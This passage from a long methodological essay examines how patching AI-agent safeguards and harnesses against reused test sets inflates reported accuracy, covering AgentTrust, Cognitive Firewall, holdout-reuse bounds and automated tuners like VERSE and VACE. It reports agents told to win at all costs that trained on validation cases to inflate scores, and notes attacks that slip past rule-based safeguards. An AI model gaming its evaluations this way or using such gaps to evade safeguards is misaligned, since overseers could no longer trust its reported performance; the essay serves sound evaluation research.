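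The paper's most important omission is the pre-patch score, which Yang could have recorded on the first run. The paper also doesn't give the number of patches or identify the cases that prompted them. It reports no second person's labels for either set, although the labelling guide recommends this check. Yang calls the second set "independent", meaning separate from the rules, but the paper doesn't mention any outside author of the cases.

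Without the pre-patch score, readers can't tell whether the patches had a tiny or a large effect. Suppose g was 0.2. If the frozen rules scored 94%, the patched rules would get about 95% of new cases right, and the published figures would be almost exactly right. If the frozen rules scored 75%, the patched rules would get only about 80% right, and even the lower published figure would be about 15 points too high. Yang did leave some failures unpatched. At 95.4%, AgentTrust still gets 29 cases wrong and misses 22 attacks.

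Anyone with the frozen rules could still run them on the 630 cases and fill this gap. Yang's public repository keeps the old releases, but the one labelled 0.4.0 may not contain the rules from before the patches.

### Three results that are hard to reconcile

The paper gives two scores for the same safeguard on the same 630 cases. The results for the five batches add up to 609 correct verdicts, or 96.7%, but the comparison with other methods gives 95.4%, or 601. These scores can't come from the same run, because the first allows only 21 errors of any kind and the second includes 22 missed attacks. Alongside the 96.7%, the paper reports accuracy of about 99% on harmless actions, 96% on "warn" cases and 93% on dangerous ones, which works out to roughly 95.3% overall.

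One run may have included the four benchmark-only rules, which explain the similar gap on the first set. But the program in the paper's instructions for reproducing the 96.7% leaves those rules out. The two runs may also have used slightly different versions of the rules or labels. Yang's follow-up paper of June 2026 gives 95.4% for the rules on these cases, so that is the safer number to quote.

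The second puzzle is the number of rules. Version 0.4.0 had 170 rules when Yang froze it. Yang then added rules in response to the new cases, but version 0.5.0, used in the published tests, also has 170. Perhaps some patches widened existing rules, or new rules replaced old ones. The release labelled 0.4.0 may already include the patches, or Yang may not have updated the count. The explanation matters because thirty new rules for thirty cases would suggest a small g, while a few wider patterns might have a much larger one.

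The third puzzle is the pattern across the batches.

| Batch | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised commands | 30 | 100% |
| Real-world, first batch | 100 | 100% |
| Real-world, second batch | 100 | 96.0% |
| Real-world, third batch | 200 | 95.5% |
| Real-world, fourth batch | 200 | 96.0% |

If the 21 errors had fallen at random among the 630 cases, the chance of none landing in the first 130 would be under 1%. The first batch of 30 cases should also be among the hardest, since Yang wrote it to defeat simple text matching. AgentTrust got all 30 right but only about 93% of the disguised commands in the later batches.

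The published percentages fit several explanations. Yang may have patched the early batches until everything passed and patched the later ones less. The later scores could then be close to the missing pre-patch score, which would reflect well on the rules. Alternatively, Yang may have patched every batch equally hard, and the later ones may contain more failures that no simple rule can fix. In that case, the pre-patch score could be much lower than 96%. The first real-world batch may also be easier, since it covers common developer tasks and the later ones cover less familiar tools.

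### A judge that nobody patched

Yang also tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, with a short prompt asking it to judge each action. It scored 82.3% on the first set and 85.1% on the second, while AgentTrust's rules scored 95.0% and 95.4%. The comparison is uneven because Yang read the rules' failures and fixed many of them, but the paper describes no similar revision of DeepSeek-V3's prompt.

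The error rates reveal another difference. The counts below are for the second set and follow from the rates in the paper.

| Type of error | Patched rules | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 22 | 6 |
| Harmless actions flagged or blocked | 4 | 6 |
| Other wrong verdicts | 3 | 82 |
| Total | 29 | 94 |

The judge missed far fewer attacks than the patched rules, although Yang claims the opposite in the paper's text. Its accuracy was lower because of its 82 other errors, which were either "warn" cases that got a different verdict or dangerous actions that it sent to a person for review. "Review" is never the right answer in either set, even though the prompt offers it as an option. The prompt also leaves out Yang's labelling guide, so the judge wasn't told how Yang separates "warn" from the neighbouring verdicts.

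A fairer test would compare the judge with the frozen rules. Another option is to revise both with similar effort on the same development cases, then compare them on new ones. The rules might still do better, and they are several hundred times faster, which matters for an agent that acts every few seconds.

Because the judge stayed the same, its scores also give a rough idea of whether the second set is harder than the first. It did slightly better on the second set, by a margin that chance could explain. A fixed list of 50 text patterns, another of Yang's comparison methods, missed 88.4% of the attacks in the first set and 85.2% in the second. So the attacks don't seem to have become harder for methods that nobody was adjusting. AgentTrust's steady 95% still doesn't show that its rules generalise, because Yang had worked on the rules with both sets.

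### A third set of cases

The follow-up paper tests the same kind of rules on another collection of cases, and this time a second person relabelled them, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.82). The rules got 48.1% right, while four language-model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

The 48.1% can't stand in for the missing pre-patch score, because the new collection consists mainly of attacks whose danger doesn't show in the text. For example, an engineer repairing a service and a thief may use the same command to read a stored password. Any text rule that stops the thief also stops the engineer, so no patch can improve g here without also raising h. Yang, who again built the test, now argues that safeguards need a language-model judge for such actions. Choosing mostly these attacks gave the judges an advantage, much as the earlier sets may have favoured the rules.

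The follow-up contains something close to a measurement of g. Yang wrote additional rules for cloud services using development cases and then tested them on the new collection. Accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, so the new rules fixed about 15% of the remaining failures, after subtracting anything they broke. In the category for cloud accounts and secrets, accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, eliminating half of the remaining failures, but it didn't change for databases, software packages or monitoring tools. The patches for the 630 cases may have had a higher g, because more of those attacks contain telltale text.

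### Prompts that learn from the test

An author can patch a screening prompt in the same way, by adding a sentence for each kind of failure. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot safeguard made of four such prompts. A separate language model uses them to check the purpose of a request, any authority the user claims, the direction of the conversation and the chatbot's draft answer. If any check finds danger, the safeguard blocks the exchange.

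Guida and colleagues tested the safeguard on four published sets of attacks. Attackers got harmful content in 45%, 10%, 30% and 74% of the conversations without it, and in 1%, 0%, 2% and 14% with it. But the researchers had developed the safeguard's prompts on the first conversations of each set and included those conversations in the results. They disclose this, and describe their lead over the competing methods as indicative because they hadn't tuned those methods to each set.

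The paper also reports a test on held-out conversations that had played no part in any calibration. Attack success was 0%, 4% and 14% on three of the four sets, compared with 0%, 2% and 14% in the main results. Each of these sets has 50 conversations, so the two-point difference is a single conversation. On this evidence, the prompts hardly overfitted. Somewhat confusingly, the limitations section lists a held-out evaluation of the prompts as future work. Perhaps the researchers wrote that sentence before running the extra test, or perhaps "calibration" doesn't cover everything they did while drafting the prompts.

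A small loss would be plausible. A sentence in a prompt can have a larger g than a text pattern because the model can apply it to situations that its author never saw. The safeguard also still worked when Guida and colleagues replaced the chatbot or the model that runs the checks. This suggests that it doesn't depend on the choice of models, but it doesn't test whether the prompts fit particular conversations too closely.

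The researchers could clear up much of the doubt without a new experiment. They don't say in the paper how many conversations they used while writing the prompts, but if they kept a record of which ones, they could report each published result separately for the conversations they had read and the ones they hadn't.

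## How much a reused held-out set can overstate accuracy

Statisticians can put an upper limit on the gap between a score and the true accuracy. The limit depends on the number of held-out cases and how much the author has learned about them. It accounts for chance and overfitting to the cases, but not for design bias.

### From one version to ten

Suppose an author freezes a safeguard and scores it once on n held-out cases drawn at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). If she wants that chance to be no more than δ, she needs

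n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 points either way (ε = 0.05) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives 738 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 630 cases, the size of Yang's second set, the margin is 5.4 points.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin of error than the usual formula because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. For a safeguard that gets about 95% of 630 cases right, the usual formula gives a margin of only 1.7 points. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful here because it extends easily to several versions of the safeguard.

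Now suppose she writes ten versions before testing any of them, scores them all and reports the best. Each version has a small chance of getting a misleading score by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is no larger than the ten chances added together, a rule that statisticians call the union bound. To keep the total below δ for T versions, she needs

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

If a developer fixes the whole list of versions before seeing any results, testing ten versions takes about 1,200 held-out cases, and testing a thousand takes only about 2,100.

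Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) present these formulas in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* for developers who want to know how large a test set to collect. They warn that the formula for T versions fails when each version depends on feedback about the previous one.

The formula fails because the sum has to include every version the author might have tested, even if she wrote only ten. If she scores version 1 on 630 cases, there are 631 possible scores, and she might write a different version 2 in response to each.

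As an extreme example, suppose a safeguard is a list of the right verdicts for 630 particular commands. If the author chooses the list before the test cases are drawn, it will almost certainly do badly on them, so it has only a tiny chance of getting a misleading score. But if she reads the cases first, she can always write the one list that scores 100%, so she is certain to end up with a misleading score.

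Using a fresh held-out set for every version restores the guarantee. With ten versions, each set needs about 1,200 cases, so she needs about 12,000 in all. That is a lot of cases, but she can read every failure in a used set and patch the rules freely, because she will test the next version on newly drawn cases.

### Counting the versions she might have written

An author who reuses one set can still get a guarantee if she can limit the number of versions that the cases might have led her to write. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the held-out cases can have influenced the safeguard by at most b bits, there are at most 2^b safeguards that she could have ended up with. Putting 2^b in place of T and solving for the margin gives

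error ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

This is called a description-length bound because b bits are enough to describe which of the possible safeguards she produced. Dwork and colleagues prove a general form that applies to any sequence of analyses on the same data. The table gives the margins for 630 cases at 95% confidence.

| Influence of the cases on the safeguard | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (frozen safeguard) | 5.4 points |
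| 10 bits | 9 points |
| 100 bits | 24 points |
| 1,000 bits | 74 points |

At 1,000 bits there is no useful guarantee, because a reported score of 95% would only guarantee a true accuracy above about 21%. A safeguard that allows every action would score more than that on Yang's second set, at 30%.

The number of bits depends on what the author learns after each test. An exact score on 630 cases has 631 possible values, or about 9.3 bits, so eleven scores total just over 100 bits. If she learns only whether a version reached a target, she learns one bit per test.

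She can do better still by stopping at the first success. She then writes version 10 only if the first nine versions have failed, and she would write the same version 10 whenever that happens. The same is true of every earlier version, so only ten versions are possible, and she needs no more cases than if she had fixed all ten in advance. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose this method for scientific research. The researcher learns from the held-out data only whether a hypothesis passed, and the number of failed hypotheses that the method can tolerate grows exponentially with the number of cases.

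Hubis and Wu's system lets developers read one set of cases as much as they like but encrypts a separate test set. After each version, it shows them one of five signals for how far apart the scores on the two sets are.

The next table applies the same counting argument to ten versions. The author wants all ten scores to be within 5 points of their true values, with 95% confidence.

| What the author learns after each version | Held-out cases needed |
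|---|---|
| Nothing until all ten are finished | 1,200 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 1,200 |
| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | 2,100 |
| One of five signals | 3,700 |
| Exact score | 18,400 |
| Anything, with a fresh set for each version | 12,000 |

Under the bound, reusing one set with exact scores takes more cases than collecting ten fresh sets, because the bound has to allow for an author who exploits every digit of every score. Real authors rarely do this, so the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

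### Scores leak slowly, failed cases all at once

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much an unscrupulous author could inflate measured accuracy using only the scores of earlier submissions. Suppose the right answer to every case is either "allow" or "block". The attacker submits k sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each case. Each set kept agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

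The false gain grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of cases. On 630 cases, 100 random submissions would produce a score of about 59%, and 630 submissions about 71%. These figures are calculated from the steps of the attack. The attacker's answers to new cases would still be right half the time. With nine submissions he would gain only about 3 points, so an honest author who checks her score a few times is unlikely to gain much by accident.

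Reading the failed cases reveals far more than a score does. If 30 of 630 cases fail, a list of which ones failed contains about 170 bits, and their text contains far more. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) counts ordinary English at about one bit per character, since so much of it is predictable. Even at that low rate, thirty commands of 60 characters each contain 1,800 bits, enough to raise the limit on the error to almost 100 points.

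However, the author may not put all that information into her rules. She might read all thirty failures and then make one short, general change. The number of different safeguards she could have ended up with depends on how much her changes can vary, so a limit on their length can replace a limit on what she read.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang use this idea to estimate how much researchers could have overfitted ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. They imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. He knows everything that was known about machine learning when he fell asleep and nothing discovered since. The researcher must describe her method in enough detail for him to reproduce the result, and b is the length of the shortest such description.

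She can leave out whatever the referee already knows. Momentum, a way of speeding up training, was well known before ImageNet, so the instruction "train with momentum 0.9" is enough. Batch normalization came later and may have become popular because it did well on test sets like this one, so she has to explain it in full and count the bits in her explanation.

Arora and Zhang worked this out for ResNet-152, a network whose five best guesses did not include the right label for 4.49% of 50,000 test images. The description took 426 bits if the referee already knew the recipe for AlexNet, an earlier network, and 1,032 bits under a more cautious count. With 95% confidence, the true error rate was then below 7.39% or 9.49%, respectively. Reuse of the test set could therefore have hidden at most about half of the errors.

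The guarantee is useful because ImageNet is large. With 630 images, the guarantee would allow a true error rate above 50%, even using the shorter description.

The same test works for patches to a safeguard. The referee knows the frozen rules but not the later cases, so the author only has to describe her changes. One patch described in 60 characters of English adds about 60 bits to the description, which raises the margin on 630 cases from 5.4 points to 19. Thirty such patches would leave no useful guarantee.

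The exercise is still a helpful way to compare patches. The referee could follow the instruction "Block the deletion of any production database". The name `shop-prod` would mean nothing to him, so the author would have to spell it out, along with every other name she copied from a failed case. The more names and exceptions a set of patches needs, the greater the risk that it overfits the test. Description length is only a guide to that risk, though, because a patch may also be long when the danger is complicated.

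### Thresholdout

An organiser can also control the feedback with an algorithm that stands between the author and the held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues designed one called Thresholdout. It needs a training set, which the author can read freely, and a held-out set that she never sees. For each new version, it works as follows:

1. It computes the version's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score.
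3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds a random error to the threshold, so the author can't work out the exact held-out score from which of the two answers she gets.

Suppose a rule set scores 95% on the training commands and 94% on the held-out ones. The author sees "95%" and learns only that the scores are close. If the held-out score is 80% instead, she might see "81%". She then knows that her rules have overfitted the training commands, but not which held-out commands they got wrong.

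Dwork and colleagues used artificial data to show the danger of reusing a held-out set in the ordinary way. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels, chosen with equal probability, so no method could predict new labels with better than 50% accuracy.

The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its relationship with the label had the same direction in the training and held-out sets and was at least as strong as a typical chance result. From these, she took the 500 with the strongest relationships in the training set and combined their votes to predict the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set.

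A single test on 10,000 cases has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and reusing the held-out set produced an error roughly nine times as large. The analyst ran many small checks against the held-out set and kept the attributes that happened to match it, without studying any individual failure.

When the analyst had to use Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real relationship with the label, and she still found a good classifier. Thresholdout did make the reported accuracy less precise. Its threshold was 4 points, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much.

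The formal guarantee requires far more held-out cases. The number of versions Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as few of the versions overfit. But the constants in the proof are so large that checking ten versions with a margin of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one requires about 4.1 million cases. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for the experiment.

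Looser settings don't make Thresholdout useful on a small benchmark either. The experiment's 4-point threshold was eight times the typical chance variation in a score on 10,000 cases. On 630 cases, the same multiple would be about 16 points, so Thresholdout would seldom detect the overfitting that a safeguard's author should worry about.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. They designed it for competitions in which teams submit answers repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old one.

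If a submission doesn't improve enough, the team learns only that it didn't. If the required improvement is 5 points, a team can get at most about twenty new scores, however many times it submits. The proof counts the bits needed to record when each improvement happened and how large it was, then applies the union bound to all the submissions that could have followed.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far. In return, the possible error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, instead of the usual four. The Ladder is built for competitions with thousands of cases, but for ten submissions on 630 cases, the theorem gives a margin of more than 30 points, whatever the step size.

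Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version that sets its own step. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error, which measures how much the difference between two versions would typically vary by chance. Suppose a new version of a safeguard fixes five of 630 cases and breaks three. The improvement is 0.32 percentage points and the standard error is 0.45, so the leaderboard keeps the old score. If the new version fixes nine cases and breaks one, the improvement is 1.27 points and the standard error is 0.50, so the leaderboard shows the new score.

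They tested this version on 1,785 submissions to a competition on photo quality, where it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred there, so the result shows mainly that the Ladder doesn't distort a ranking that is already sound. In the attack with random submissions, the Ladder kept the false gain small, while scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated.

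The Ladder assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A group of developers who each test their own versions and share their results would create a similar problem.

Neither algorithm helps if the author can read the held-out cases. The practical Ladder would accept a patch that fixes just two failures and breaks nothing, so an author who can see the failures could reach 100% by fixing two at a time.

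### What happened to heavily reused test sets

Researchers had tested image-recognition models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for years without any of these precautions. The new test sets that Recht and colleagues built suggest that the scores did not become almost meaningless, although the worst-case theory says they could have.

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet. An automatically tuned network at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

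Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to differences between the old and new images, and found that even small differences could be enough. They asked paid workers to pick out the images that matched a label, then built three versions of the new ImageNet test set that differed in how many workers had to agree on an image. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in one version, 3.2 points below in another and 2.1 points above in the third. All the images came from the same pool and had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which to include moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

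The experiment can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would leave the order and the trend unchanged. Recht and colleagues suggest that only a new test set drawn from exactly the same source could settle this. However, Arora and Zhang point out that models older than ImageNet, which nobody could have tuned to its test images, lost about as much accuracy.

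Prediction contests on the website Kaggle come close to the missing experiment. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the contest but their private scores only at the end. Because the split is random, systematically better scores on the public part are a direct sign of overfitting.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores closely matched in all but one, whose organisers confirmed that the split hadn't been properly random.

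The best submissions had the most opportunity to overfit, so the researchers also examined the top 10% separately. In one of the four largest competitions, with 24,532 submissions, this group's public scores were about one point too high. In another, they were slightly too low. Statistical tests found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was usually small.

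Two other competitions stood out among the top submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 cases, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so that set contained much less independent information than its size suggests. Roelofs and colleagues excluded both as outliers, which is reasonable for a study of typical competitions. But a safeguard benchmark with 50 cases per category, all written by one author, probably resembles these two competitions more than the typical ones.

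### Why hand-written patches may be different

Two explanations for the good results have some support. One is that researchers unintentionally behave like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that if people use the test set only to check whether a new version scores well above the previous best, they learn too little from it to overfit.

Researchers also have less choice of model than it seems. Recht and colleagues note that almost everyone trained similar networks in a similar way on the same images. The networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. A researcher can't easily correct a network's answer on one test image alone, because retraining changes its answers on many others too.

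A rule set has no such limitation, because its author can write a rule that matches one command and leaves the other 629 verdicts unchanged. If she keeps a patch because it fixes a case she has just read, she also isn't behaving like the Ladder. Kaggle entrants, by contrast, learn only their scores, not which answers were wrong.

A smaller test set makes the difference larger. Thirty patches that each fix one case, which might take an afternoon to write, would raise accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points on the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers usually test on. They would add 4.8 points on a set of 630 cases and 60 points on a category with 50 cases.

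The studies of ImageNet and Kaggle don't test this kind of reuse, so an author can't cite them as evidence that her patched score is accurate. Hand-patched safeguards don't necessarily overfit badly, though, since some patches have a large g.

She can use her own records to set a much tighter limit on the overstatement than the description-length bound gives. Suppose her frozen rules got 570 of 630 new cases right, or 90.5%, and her patched rules get 601 of the same cases right, or 95.4%. The cases had no influence on the frozen rules, so she can say with 95% confidence that those rules' true accuracy is at least 85.1%. If the patches never turn a right answer into a wrong one, the patched rules are at least as accurate, and the published 95.4% is too high by no more than about 10 points. Without the pre-patch score, she would have to rely on the description-length bound, which for thirty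 patches of 60 characters each gives a limit of almost 100 points.

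## When software agents do the tuning

An author who patches rules by hand can try only a limited number of versions in a week. A language-model agent can now do this work on its own. It reads the failed cases, edits the rules or the prompt, reruns the cases, keeps or rejects the edit, and starts over.

Most research on automated tuning concerns an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around a language model. The model itself often stays unchanged. A safeguard made of rules or screening prompts is also text and code, so an agent could tune it in the same way.

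With automation, each iteration takes little human effort. In one of the studies below, a single tuning run took between 15 and 47 hours and included more than 1,000 attempts at tasks. The tuning agent can also read the full record of every attempt, which few people would have the patience to do. Both changes give the tested cases more chances to influence the result.

Agents also have an advantage over human authors, who can't forget the failures they have read. Researchers can control exactly what an agent sees, and they can replace it with a fresh copy that has no memory of the test cases.

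### Passing the result on in 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used fresh agents to investigate why heavily reused test sets have stayed reliable. They suspected that successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly. If so, the description-length bound would allow them to overfit only a little.

In the experiment, an agent called the explorer writes a program that trains a model, receives the model's score on a validation set it can't see, and tries to improve the program. It can do this several hundred times. Whenever the score is a new best, a second agent reads the explorer's records and summarises the method in at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third agent, the reproducer, gets only the summary, the training data and some starter code. All three agents are copies of Claude Opus.

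One summary for an image task gives the type of network, the size of its layers and a few training settings. Nothing else that the explorer learned from the validation set can reach the reproducer. If the reproducer's model scores just as well, the explorer's success probably didn't depend on quirks of individual validation cases.

The researchers used eight datasets:

- predicting income from census records
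- classifying artificial gene data
- judging whether film reviews are positive
- classifying images, with CIFAR-10 and with ImageNet
- generating images
- predicting text
- predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer

Apart from the text task, the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 cases.

The explorers set 41 new best scores. For 38 of them, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it, with either length of summary. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With a blank summary, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information. On the text task, one explorer's program had about 30 non-standard settings, yet a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its performance. With 8 tokens, performance fell sharply.

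The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout set. In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues used a simplified version of the Ladder, telling the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. These explorers did at least as well on the holdout set for all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

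This one-bit feedback also gives a formal guarantee, because it shows the explorer only which of its attempts were improvements. The experiment allowed 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. With 5,000 validation cases, the margin of error after the seventh improvement is 4.7 points. By the same formula, it would be about 13 points with 630 cases. A tighter version of the formula, for accuracy scores, would guarantee that a safeguard scoring 95% on those 630 cases has a true accuracy of at least about 87%. An author could therefore let an agent try 50 versions of her rules and still publish a meaningful lower limit on accuracy, provided the agent reads failures only from a separate development set.

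### Agents told to win at all costs

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explorers overfit. They told the explorers that their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy, and let them read the individual validation cases and labels. They also used smaller validation sets for five of the datasets, in one case only 200 images. They added wrong labels to two of these five, which rewards a model for memorising.

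The agents responded by training their models on the validation cases. For 38 of 102 new bests, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with a 128-token summary fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score in all 38. They also fell short in 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce was a sensitive test for these gaps, with a few false positives.

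This overfitting was crude, and a reproducer without the validation cases could not copy it. The alarm might miss milder overfitting. The researchers also changed the instructions and the agents' access together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. But the agents could not have trained on cases they couldn't read, and a safeguard's author who patches her failures has the same access to cases and labels that these agents had.

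### What the optimizer learns from validation

The next step is to decide which edits to keep. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer, a language model that tunes the harness of a separate coding agent. The agent fixes reported problems in public software projects. The researchers split these problems into 110 training tasks, 50 validation tasks and a test set.

Each round of tuning works as follows:

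1. The optimizer reads the records of failed training tasks and drafts an edit.
2. It can run the draft on up to three training tasks before submitting it. A task counts as fixed only if the agent succeeds twice.
3. The optimizer produces up to three candidates, and a comparison on at most 12 training tasks selects one.
4. The selected harness runs on the 50 validation tasks.

After six rounds, the two harnesses with the best validation scores run again, and the better one becomes the final version. The validation set can therefore keep a bad edit out of the final version, though it doesn't block the edit between rounds.

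The optimizer never sees the text of a validation task or the record of an attempt at one. After each round, it learns the overall accuracy, which tasks its edit fixed or broke, whether each change recurred in a second run, and which errors the harness code produced most often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback can inflate validation accuracy. They prove a limit on the error that, like the description-length bound, depends on how many different messages the optimizer could have received.

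The table applies their formula to 50 validation tasks and six rounds, with 95% confidence.

| What the optimizer learns after each round | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 points |
| Whether the harness improved | 32 points |
| Exact accuracy | 55 points |
| Which tasks changed from right to wrong or back | no useful guarantee |

VERSE gives the kind of feedback in the last row. Wang and colleagues say the formula is informative only when the number of possible messages is small relative to the size of the validation set. Their evidence that the tuning works comes instead from two test sets that weren't used for it. One has 108 Python tasks from March 2026. The other has 107 tasks in five programming languages from a July 2026 release, all newer than anything used for tuning.

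The starting harness solved 34.0% of the March tasks and 27.4% of the July tasks. The best VERSE harness solved 42.3% and 37.7%, so its gain carried over to later tasks and other languages. An earlier optimizer, Meta-Harness, gained about 5 points on the March tasks but only about 1 on the July tasks. An author who had tested only on the March tasks would have missed this difference. Each result comes from a single tuning run, so another run could turn out differently.

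Wang and colleagues also tested three other published optimizers. The papers on two of them, AHE and HarnessX, had reported results on the same tasks used for tuning. On the unseen March tasks, AHE's harness did no better than the starting harness. For HarnessX, selection on the validation tasks favored the starting harness over every edited version. The third, Self-Harness, produced a harness that solved only 29.6% of tasks. The comparison is not neutral, because Wang and colleagues built VERSE to improve on these methods and rebuilt them with different models, but it does show that hours of tuning can produce no improvement on new tasks.

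### Reading every trace isn't enough

In the logs of 18 tuning runs, the edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134 that had previously passed, counting only changes that held up in a second run. Only one in ten of the training tasks that an optimizer predicted it would fix passed in the next round.

A failed attempt can be over a hundred steps long, and its record may not reveal the cause. When researchers inserted a fault into such records, a model reading them named the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. Running a draft is a better test, but a draft fixed a previously failing task in only 17 of 170 trial runs.

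In another comparison, the optimizer could revise its own prompts and tools as well as the coding agent's harness. When it couldn't run drafts, it recorded untested lessons, and no later harness beat the starting one on validation. When it could run drafts, the final harness solved 41.1% of the March tasks. Optimizers that revised themselves also learned to check whether a draft broke tasks that already worked. They included such a task in 34 of their 81 trial runs, compared with 2 of 89 for optimizers that couldn't revise themselves.

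### A gate with 53 questions

A stricter approach is to reject an edit immediately if it doesn't improve the validation score. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule while alternating between training a model and revising its harness. After each stage of training, the updated model attempts the same validation tasks with the old harness and with a proposed new one, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

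Qi and colleagues tested the method on OfficeQA, which consists of questions about documents, and AutomationBench, which covers office workflows. Of 44 proposed harnesses, 25 scored higher than the old one, 2 tied and 17 scored lower. They present the 17 rejections as evidence that the gate is necessary.

But the gate can't distinguish real improvement from luck. It accepted one OfficeQA proposal that raised accuracy from 41.5% to 45.3%, or two more correct answers out of 53. An agent may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and in the VERSE study, half of all changes in validation results disappeared when the tasks ran again. A proposal with no effect would pass VACE's gate almost half the time. Some of the 25 accepted harnesses were probably no better than the ones they replaced, and some of the 17 rejected ones were probably harmless.

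On the test tasks, the gated method beat a version without the gate by 4.6 points on OfficeQA and 7.0 on AutomationBench. The gate may well have helped, but the comparison used only one trained agent per method.

Qi and colleagues don't compare their validation and test scores directly. The next table compares them for the agent before tuning and for the version with the best validation score, which they chose for the final test.

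| | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning: validation | 30.3% | 53.1% |
| Before tuning: test | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| Selected version: validation | 60.4% | 81.4% |
| Selected version: test | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Gap before tuning | −1.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Gap after tuning | 15.1 points | 6.2 points |

The OfficeQA validation questions were, if anything, slightly harder for the untuned agent than the test questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap. Selecting the best of many noisy scores could explain much of it. With 53 questions, a score of about 60% has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and the 12 OfficeQA comparisons alone produced two dozen scores. Overfitting to the validation questions may explain some of the rest. An author who published the validation score would have claimed twice the improvement that the test showed.

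The gaps in the study by Bertran and colleagues were much smaller, probably because their validation sets were at least about a hundred times larger. Safeguard benchmarks are usually closer in size to the validation sets in the VACE study.

### Does this carry over to safeguards?

The studies described so far measure capabilities, such as fixing software or answering questions, but some of their lessons apply to any benchmark. A small validation set gives noisy scores whether the cases are software bugs or dangerous commands, and the limits on what feedback can reveal don't depend on the task.

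The finding that good methods fit into 32 tokens is harder to apply here, because a rule can fix just one case. A 128-token summary has room for a dozen short names copied from failed commands. Twelve such fixes would raise accuracy by 24 points in a category with 50 cases, and a reproducer could copy all of them. The formal bound helps little at this size, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it could allow an error of 55 points for a 32-token summary on 630 cases.

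An author could adapt the experiment by banning names and other details of individual cases from the summary. A fresh agent would receive the development cases and a summary such as "block the deletion of any production database", then write its own rules. If the original rules did much better on the validation cases, their advantage might come from narrow patches or from sensible details that the summary left out, so the author would need to check where the two sets of rules disagree.

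Safeguards also face attackers who will try to avoid any rule they discover, whereas a software bug doesn't change when an agent learns to fix it. Even a well-run test on later cases can't cover attacks that people have yet to design in response to the safeguard.

A tuning agent that notices false positives more easily than missed attacks may also reduce the first by increasing the second.

### When missed attacks are invisible

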